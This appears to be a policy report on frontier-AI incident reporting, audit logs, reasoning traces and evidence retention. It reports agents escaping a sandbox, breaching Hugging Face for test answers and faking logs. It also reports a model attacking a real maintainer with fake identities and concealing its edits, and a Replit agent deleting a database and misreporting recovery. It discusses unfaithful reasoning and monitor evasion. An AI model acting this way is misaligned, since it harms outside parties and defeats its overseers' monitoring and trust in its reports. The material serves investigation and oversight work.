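In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and switched off safety filters it uses in its public products. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined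 the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws on frontier-AI incidents in force at the time. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in 2027, define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The breach caused nothing like this. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

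- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything or had merely used every available means to solve the task.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** The breach happened during a test, but the test was for hacking inside a sandbox, not for attacks on real companies. This condition was arguably met.
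- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since there was limited financial loss and no injury.

Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that there was deception, but it helps less in arguing that the incident met the third condition. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

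Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it has to report, even though reporting is meant to gather the information needed to settle them. In the case of the faked logs, for example, a company deciding in the first week might have concluded in good faith that there was no deception, and under SB 53 nobody outside the company would have checked.

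Even if the breach had qualified, when the 15 days began would have been disputed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The deadline would have passed by mid-June if counted from May, or fallen on 5 August if counted from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the connection to its testing. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made that connection. A verifiable identity on the agents' outgoing requests might have shortened the delay, though agents that have escaped a sandbox may well strip such labels.

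OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta say that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that the breach met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and note that the Commission guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) disagrees about this case but argues that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

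### GovAI's criticism

The public learned the details of the breach from OpenAI and from investigators the company chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, treats the case as evidence that current regimes neither reveal such incidents reliably nor spread the lessons. California required no report. The EU received one, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

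In a brief, GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would handle serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to identify, and plan fixes, which someone would later check. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

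The recommendation on data is probably the most important one for audit trails. A wider duty to report would still produce poor reports if the developer had kept only a summary of what its agents did. An independent investigator can start late as long as the logs have not been deleted.

### The case for narrow thresholds

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. This limit is sensible because an authority with a small staff may overlook a dangerous report among hundreds of trivial ones. A company under attack should spend its time stopping the attack rather than filling in forms. A clear injury threshold is also easier to apply than a judgement about how close an event came to disaster.

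A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if reporting depends on the findings of a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has an incentive to do it less thoroughly or skip it.

These objections are strongest when each report takes a lot of work. A full investigation of every sandbox failure would be excessive, but SB 53's four items could fit on one page, and only a small number of companies train frontier models. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad triggers for brief notices and narrow ones for demanding disclosures. They would also allow slower or periodic reports for incidents that need no emergency response. This seems right for frontier developers. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen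 the AI law it once fought*.

The same broad trigger would be harder to justify for a fleet of drones, where minor deviations happen every day. The threshold should therefore depend partly on how many events it would catch and how many people are available to review them.

### The October 2026 US guidance

Federal guidance now defines an AI incident without requiring harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the US standards institute, an intelligence agency and the national cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's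 term for advanced AI.)

In this guidance, a control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If planted text in a wind warning had told the dispatcher to send every drone along the river, the reroutes would not be a control incident, although they might well be a cybersecurity incident. The separate context and delegation fields would help an investigator tell the two apart.

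D-17's landing was not a control incident either, because the dispatcher had authority to change the route, a person approved the change, and the failure was an old battery reading. If the dispatcher had instead bypassed the approval step and sent D-17 on a safe flight, aviation law might not require a report. The event could still be a control incident, since the guidance covers physical equipment as well as computers. A company that uses only one of these definitions will miss some events that the other covers.

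Hoefer notes that, besides notifying the government, the guidance calls for preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes. It also recommends that companies create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents to them, which could have helped in Philadelphia. The guidance recommends that companies set their own severity scores but leaves a common scale for future work, so two developers could rate the same breakout quite differently.

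### A federal process still in design

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, but the White House is building a reporting process anyway. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will design the system developers will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force reportedly discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting.

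The task force has changed its approach to enforcement. In October, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. In November, it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that companies would report critical incidents, according to an unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

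The change makes sense if fear of penalties is the main obstacle to reporting. But limits on regulatory liability would not necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits, and a recommendation to agencies protects it less than a law would, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise saying as little as possible.

### Why companies under-report near misses

The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that was not a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. By the second definition, D-17's landing was a near miss. A company and its regulator could therefore count different numbers of near misses in the same log if they used different definitions.

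Somebody has to recognise a near miss before anyone can report it. A crash leaves damage, but a drone that lands with 2% charge looks much like one that lands with 20%. After a near miss, there is no injured person to complain and no other company to find an intruder on its servers, so people outside the organisation usually won't know about it if staff keep quiet.

Hoefer observes that a candid report may also help someone sue the company, because it may show exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and developing shared standards, which AI incidents currently lack. Just culture, which protects staff who report honest mistakes, helps overcome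 reluctance to report within the company.

Confidentiality makes reporting easier but limits what others can learn. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. California's emergency office will instead publish a report on critical safety incidents, starting in 2027. A good report could show other developers which controls keep failing without naming the companies.

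### Automatic detection and too many reports

Automatic detection solves the recognition problem better than it solves the others. Software can check every landing for low charge and every command for a missing approval, and its checks are not affected by fatigue or fear of losing a job. It cannot detect an event that nobody logged, and managers can still decide not to pass on what it finds.

It could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. In *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel, who heads safety data management at EASA, says occurrence reporting in EASA's member states doubled in eight years while staffing did not. In 2024, EASA itself received 18,000 reports, including follow-ups, or about 72 per working day. Powel attributes part of the rise to Regulation 376/2014, so the doubling does not mean flying became twice as dangerous.

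The filter described earlier for the drone dispatcher would produce about 411 alerts a quarter, or roughly 1,640 a year. If eleven companies of that size filed all their alerts, they would file about as many reports as EASA received in all of 2024. Nearly all of the alerts would be false, so a company that filed them unchecked would leave the checking to the authority, whose staff know far less about the dispatcher.

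EASA is developing AI tools to help with its existing workload by summarising reports, suggesting entries for mandatory fields, highlighting changes in follow-ups and proposing risk classifications, with people still involved. Powel expects greater consistency but asks whether the tools will smooth out important details. Serious accidents often involve unusual events, or ordinary events that coincide in an unusual way, and a summary is most likely to omit these details.

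Processing a report with several tools in a row could make this worse. Suppose a controller describes an event, the company's software rewrites the description, and the authority's software summarises the result. Each version may be reasonable, yet the last may omit the controller's remark that the battery display had frozen twice that week. The original text and the identifiers of the supporting action records should therefore stay attached to the report.

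Near misses may also need to be reported differently from serious incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, distinguishes formal notification of an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Reports of individual near misses could go mostly to that exchange, while the authority receives regular totals. NHTSA already takes a similar approach to automated vehicles by accepting monthly reports of minor crashes.

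The drone company, for example, could report each forced landing near people individually and submit a monthly count of reroutes based on old battery readings. The count should come with the number of flights, the detection rule and its version, and the number of commands that appeared in only one of the two logs. Without this information, the authority could not tell whether a rise came from worse flying, a stricter rule or a repaired logger.

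## What the records can and cannot show about causes

An investigator with a complete and unaltered log of D-17's flight would still have to work out why the dispatcher chose that route and why the company let it choose on such poor information. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, say that investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. When an AI system is involved, it helps to ask separately why the model made its choice and why the company made its decisions, because the two questions call for evidence that has little in common.

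| Question | Answer for D-17 | Evidence that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The drone followed route R-8 and ran low on charge | Action records, the gateway's log, the drone's own data |
| Why did the AI choose it? | The dispatcher forecast enough charge from an old reading | The exact inputs, the model's written reasoning, reruns with changed inputs |
| Why did the organisation allow it? | Nobody had set a limit on the age of a reading | Risk assessments, change approvals, staffing plans, emails, interviews |

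### Reconstructing the sequence

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, raises all three questions. AISI had given agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

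AISI's network monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then reconstructed the sequence of events from transcripts of the runs. The transcripts were better evidence than the public web pages, because the agent had edited its earlier activity there to look harmless after somebody challenged it.

A record is useful only once someone finds the relevant part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had held on record for about seven months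 without knowing. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

### The agent's own account

Somebody has to check an agent's account of what it did, even though asking the agent is quicker than searching transcripts. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried it and it worked.

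The agent also wrote that it had panicked, which is harder to check than the claim about the rollback. The model produced this explanation after the deletion, when asked about it, and a person in that position might plausibly say the same thing. The explanation is not a measurement of anything that happened in the model when it issued the command.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use the deletion of a production database as one of their motivating cases. They say the review must determine which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. Records from the database, the harness and the approval system could answer all three questions without the agent's account. Replit's remedies included separating development databases from live ones, which suggests an organisational cause regardless of what the agent's "panic" was.

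### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A saved copy of this text is a reasoning trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their action record. They argue that traces differ between suppliers and model versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a supplier's contract may forbid logging them.

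Others consider the traces too useful to lose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models reason in human language, overseers can look in the traces for an intent to misbehave, although they will miss some cases.

AISI's follow-up investigation shows what a reasoning trace can add to an action log. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Opus 5, another Anthropic model, in 1%. In runs where the models held back, Opus 5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5's was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. An action log would contain no delivered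 attack in either case, but an operator should be much more worried about Mythos 5.

The privacy objection seems manageable. The Agent Flight Recorder can already encrypt the contents of each event, store them apart from the log, and release the key for one event at a time. Reasoning traces could go into the same store, with a hash of each trace in the action record. AISI and Anthropic made a similar compromise in their investigation, letting a few researchers read the full transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones.

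The contractual objection is harder to answer, because an operator cannot keep text it never receives. A model may also return only a summary of its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues ran most of their Mythos 5 exercises with summarised reasoning, but used a separate set with the full text to analyse what the model had considered. A log that holds summaries should label them as summaries.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

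*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, compared models' explanations with a cause the researchers had planted. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint at one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the results show that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer.

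In the AISI investigation, the models' reasoning often left out the possibility of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at runs in which a model went ahead with an attack in a replica of the July incident. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of these runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When the team asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was simulated, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Some answers also cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although it was the correct date.

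All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The team takes this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning leans towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They also note that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid arguments, so a simple lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

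The comparison between models is fairly persuasive, but the one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, and a reviewer is less likely to judge a bad argument clearly invalid when its conclusion is true, so bad arguments that the maintainer was real may have been missed. Repeating the test with a simulated target would show whether the errors still favoured the attack.

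A biased trace can mislead the people or software reading it. In one of Anthropic's separate incidents, the company's monitoring program probably would not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. People may do no better, since readers in the Hearsay tests often missed alterations when they had only one account.

Traces may also become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect proxies that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

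Operators should probably keep the traces anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily verify the traces, but say they could not have understood the incident without them. An investigator can use a trace much like a witness statement, as a source of ideas to test against other evidence.

### Replaying a decision

One way to test an idea about a model's choice is to run the model again. For D-17, engineers would need to have saved:

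- **The complete input**, including the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the wind warning, the battery reading and the descriptions of the tools the model could use.
- **The model**, meaning the exact version and a way to run it. An operator that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep old versions available.
- **The settings**, such as how much reasoning the model may do and how much randomness it uses in choosing words.
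- **The surroundings**, meaning the harness version and the replies that other systems gave.

Engineers need the items themselves, not only their hashes.

For long tasks, the records also need to include summaries of the agent's history, which are easy to forget. When the history grows too long for the model, the harness often replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the model acts on the summary and not on the original events. In the AISI incident, the summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". An investigator who had saved every event but not the summary would have replayed the decision with different input from what the model had.

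Even with everything saved, rerunning the model may produce a different output. Models usually pick each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. Turning this randomness off does not always prevent differences, because computers round their results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests are running. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

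A single rerun proves little, so engineers should rerun the decision many times and measure how often the model makes the same choice. Suppose they run the dispatcher 50 times on the saved inputs. If it chooses route R-8 in 46 runs, the original choice was typical of that model in that situation. If it chooses R-8 only once, the original choice was a rare one that came up by chance, and the company should ask what other rare choices the dispatcher might make. Neither result would show that the log was wrong.

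### Rerunning with a changed input

Engineers can learn more by changing one input and leaving the rest alone. Suppose they replace the 24-minute-old battery reading with a current one, and the dispatcher chooses R-8 in 3 out of 50 runs instead of 46. This is strong evidence that the old reading led the dispatcher to choose R-8, and it does not depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

The old reading was not necessarily the only cause of the reroute, because removing the wind warning would probably have prevented it too. The company will care more about the reading because it can control the age of its data but not the wind.

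Järviniemi and colleagues applied this method to the AISI incident. They cut the transcript of the worst run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and produced a compaction summary. They replaced the misleading words with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. A simulator supplied the replies to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

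After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the team asked it directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three puts the true rate of stopping below about 12%. When the team then added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

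In reruns of the July incident, correcting Mythos 5's notes to say that the maintainer was a real person did not stop the attack. Mistaking a real person for a simulated one therefore seems an incomplete explanation for the model's behavior. There are at least two possibilities: the model's view of the maintainer may have had little influence on its actions, or the model may have kept reasoning its way back to the same view whatever its notes said. The team's hypothesis of motivated reasoning fits the second better. A direct prohibition had a large effect in the reruns, while factual evidence had almost none.

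The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. An investigator who interviews a model after an accident should therefore try several wordings before relying on any one answer.

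The study has limits that would apply to most replays of this kind:

- The main reruns all start from one moment in one transcript, and "continuing the attack" includes preparing for one.
- Because the team neutralised the summary's wording in every rerun, the results do not show how much the original wording contributed.
- A model may notice that it is in a simulation. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison for this reason. In the 100 exercises, its reasoning described the replies to its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs.
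- A rerun can show which inputs a model responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. The team suspects that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but it had no access to the details of the training.

The problem of models suspecting that they are being tested is likely to grow. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also raised the possibility more often in its reasoning that somebody was testing its alignment, so the team could not tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. This should affect the drone company's replays less, because a battery reading is easier to fake convincingly than the whole internet.

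### Why the organisation allowed it

In its report, AISI acknowledges its own part in the incident. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. General security monitoring caught the traffic, rather than a system built to watch the exercise as it ran. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

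A transcript can show a misconfigured prompt or a missing instruction, but not why nobody reconsidered internet access, because people made that decision, or never made one, months earlier and outside the system. An investigator needs meeting notes, risk assessments and interviews to find that out. AISI was also investigating itself here, and it has arranged for METR to carry out an independent review.

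The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the advantage of independence when it investigated the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test vehicle. On 18 March 2018, a car operated by Uber hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's data showed that its system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

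In this case, the log and the design documents together largely explained the system's behaviour, because engineers had written the rules for tracking and braking. A language model has no equivalent rules, so the AISI team had to run experiments.

The driving data could not show why the operator, who was alone in the car, was not watching the road, or why Uber relied on one person. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down repeatedly, and a streaming company's records showed a programme playing on the operator's phone. The NTSB also found that Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed the footage of its operators. Its 2019 report listed the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. With only the car's sensor and software log, the investigators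 might have recommended better tracking software and missed both the operator's distraction and Uber's failings.

### What an approval leaves unknown

The approval entry for D-17's reroute does not show whether Okafor, the duty controller, read the prompt, knew that a forecast could be based on an old reading, or felt free to refuse.

More logging would help a little. If the console also recorded when the prompt appeared, investigators could tell that a response half a second later came too soon for anyone to have read it properly. If the response took twenty seconds, the operator might have been thinking carefully or talking on the telephone. A saved image of the screen would show what information was available, which is often more useful than trying to establish what the operator noticed.

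The company could also run the changed-input test on people by showing the same prompt to other controllers in a simulator, with and without the age of the battery reading, and counting how many approve the route. If nearly all approve it without the age and most refuse it with the age, the prompt is a better explanation than any failing of Okafor's. The result would still not establish what Okafor was thinking that afternoon, so somebody should ask Okafor, under the protections of a just culture.

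Without such checks, the approval field makes it easy to blame the approver. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors not entirely in their control. An action record could make this worse because it includes the approver's signature but does not record the manager who approved the design of the prompt.

### Reading a log with the ending in mind

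People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in the 1970s, and a full log contains many details that can look like obvious warnings once the outcome is known. Anyone who reads D-17's record after the forced landing will see the 24-minute-old battery reading and wonder how the controller could have missed it. At 16:05, that reading was one value among many, and the prompt did not display it.

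Reasoning traces can contain statements that support opposite conclusions about what the agent knew. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", although it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. A reader could cite the first as evidence that the agent knew what it was doing, or the second as evidence of an honest mistake.

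Comparing the event with ordinary ones helps correct for hindsight. Suppose the company finds that 500 of the quarter's 40,000 reroutes used a battery reading more than 20 minutes old, and that 499 of those flights landed normally. The old reading could still be a serious hazard worth fixing. But a controller who had approved dozens of such routes without trouble had little reason to expect this one to fail, and it is more useful to ask why nobody had noticed the old readings on the other 499.

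The company could also give a reviewer D-17's records only up to 16:05:07, mixed with those of several reroutes that ended safely, and ask which ones look dangerous. If the reviewer does not pick out D-17, the report should not describe the danger as obvious. The company should do this early, before everyone in the office has heard about the landing, because the reviewer must not already know about it.

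## Retention, access and legal weight after an incident

D-17's operator can rerun the dispatcher's decision only while it still has the original inputs, and a court may ask for those inputs years after the engineers have finished with them. Whether anyone can produce them depends largely on what staff do in the first few days after the incident.

### Freezing and copying the records

A legal hold is an instruction to staff and suppliers to stop deleting anything relevant. For encrypted records, it must also stop the routine destruction of old keys, because the records cannot be read without them.

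Copying the drone's memory takes four steps:

1. Connect the memory through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read data but not change it. Simply switching the drone on could overwrite something.
2. Hash the original, copy it and hash the copy. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact.
3. Seal the original and one copy, and give the engineers another copy to work on.
4. Start a custody log of who held each item, when, why, and what its hash was at each handover.

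Nobody can seal a cloud service in the same way, so staff have to export the relevant entries. They should keep the search query as well as the results, because a search for the identifier rr-0917, for example, would miss any entry that lacked it.

Hashing a copy of a log cannot reveal changes made before the log was copied. If engineers hash the dispatch log at 18:40, somebody could have changed it at any point between the landing at 16:16 and then. A checkpoint that reached the aviation authority at 16:20 would reduce that period to four minutes.

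In US federal civil cases, a party must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then fails to take reasonable steps and loses irreplaceable electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof of intent. An operator that forgot to suspend a two-week deletion cycle would probably avoid these measures.

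### How long to keep them

Minimum retention periods vary widely, even for records of the same event.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Flight recorder data after an accident or serious incident (EU) | 60 days, unless investigators direct otherwise |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system (EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | 6 months |
| A medical device maker's file on a reportable event (US) | 2 years, or the device's expected life if longer |
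| Sensor data from before an autonomous vehicle's collision (California) | 3 years |
| Results of safety assurance (US, Part 5) | 5 years |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system (EU AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

Article 19 of the EU AI Act sets the log retention duty for the provider of an AI system, and Article 26 sets it for the organisation using the system. Each party must keep only the logs under its control, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Neither article will apply before December 2027, and neither covers aircraft directly.

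Harm can take much longer than six months to surface. Anthropic held the record of its January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed what it contained. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. Legal claims can come later still. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It gives injured people three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The final cut-off is normally ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer could therefore have to defend a decision whose log it lawfully deleted nine years earlier.

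CEN's draft logging standard partly closes this gap. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better test than a fixed number of months, although it gives the provider no clear end date for retention when an illness develops slowly.

At one event per second, the Agent Flight Recorder would produce about 16 gigabytes a year, so ten years of basic records would fit on a cheap memory card. The full inputs take up more space and contain most of the personal data. A sensible compromise is to keep the basic records for as long as claims are possible, and the full inputs for a shorter period unless an event triggers a hold.

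### Who can obtain them

Safety investigators have the strongest access rights. In the EU, Regulation 996/2010 gives them immediate access to flight recorders and other relevant recordings. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a regulator will be able to obtain a high-risk system's logs from its provider by making a reasoned request.

Victims have weaker rights. Someone injured by D-17 could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request their own personal data, but the battery reading is not about them. The Product Liability Directive is more useful because it lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose what it holds, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, since an operator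 that cannot produce a log may be worse off than one whose log reflects badly on it.

### Opening one record at a time

Few of these people need the whole log. The Agent Flight Recorder can release a single record because it encrypts each one with its own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in two stages, using a one-way function called HKDF:

epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)

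event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)

To disclose record 4182, the operator gives the auditor the record's encrypted contents, event key and Merkle proof. The auditor decrypts the contents, hashes them, compares the result with the hash in the log and follows the proof to the checkpoint. HKDF derives each event key from the key for its epoch, the batch of events that share a checkpoint. Because HKDF works in only one direction, the auditor cannot use the key for record 4182 to find the epoch key or open record 4183.

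The operator still chooses which records to disclose and could release only the favorable ones. However, the log leaves sequence numbers, times and tool names unencrypted, so an auditor can see which records were withheld and ask for them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court could compel the operator to hand over an epoch key, which opens every record in that epoch. With 100 events per epoch, an order about one reroute could expose 99 other records. Epochs with fewer events would expose fewer records but require more checkpoints.

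### Erasing the contents but keeping the chain

The same separation lets an operator erase personal data without breaking the hash chain. If the chain covers only the hash of each record's contents, every link still verifies after the contents become unreadable. The operator can make an encrypted record unreadable by destroying its only key, even if encrypted copies survive in old backups.

Destroying a derived key is not enough to erase a record, because anyone with the epoch key can recalculate the event key, and anyone with the master secret can recalculate both. An operator that wants to erase single records by destroying keys should therefore give each record its own random key, and must track every copy of that key. Derived keys are easier to manage but suit disclosure better than erasure.

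Kodathala's gateway avoids the problem by erasing a row's encrypted contents but keeping the row. It marks the row as redacted and adds an entry for the redaction to the chain, so a later reader can distinguish scheduled erasure from tampering. The operator would have to switch this process off during a legal hold, because if a record were redacted in the week after an accident, the log would show that it had been erased but not what it had contained.

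A hash that is kept after its record is erased can also reveal the record's contents. If the only unknown in the record is a ten-digit telephone number, a good graphics card can hash all ten billion possibilities in seconds and find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the contents before hashing prevents this, provided the value is destroyed along with the contents.

### What data-protection law leaves open

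The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased but does not define erasure. Austria's data-protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company could comply by making data irreversibly anonymous, which suggests that destroying the key to encrypted data might also count as erasure. But the encrypted data would still exist, and someone could read it with a stolen copy of the key or by exploiting a future weakness in the cipher.

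The status of the leftover hash is also uncertain. The European Data Protection Board's April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains generally treat hashed and encrypted personal data as personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace names can be personal for a body that can link it to someone, but not for a recipient that cannot. By that reasoning, a checkpoint might be personal data for the drone company but not for the aviation authority. The safest course is therefore to keep names and addresses out of anything sent to a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

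Retention is a third difficulty because the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim but sets no threshold for how likely the claim has to be. D-17's forced landing clearly justifies keeping that afternoon's records, but it is much harder to justify keeping every controller's approvals for ten years in case one matters. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data about them that it would otherwise delete, if they need it for a legal claim.

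### Authenticity and reliability in US courts

A US federal judge has to consider whether a record offered as evidence is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a party to meet this standard by describing a system and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate from a qualified person instead of witness testimony, and Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes.

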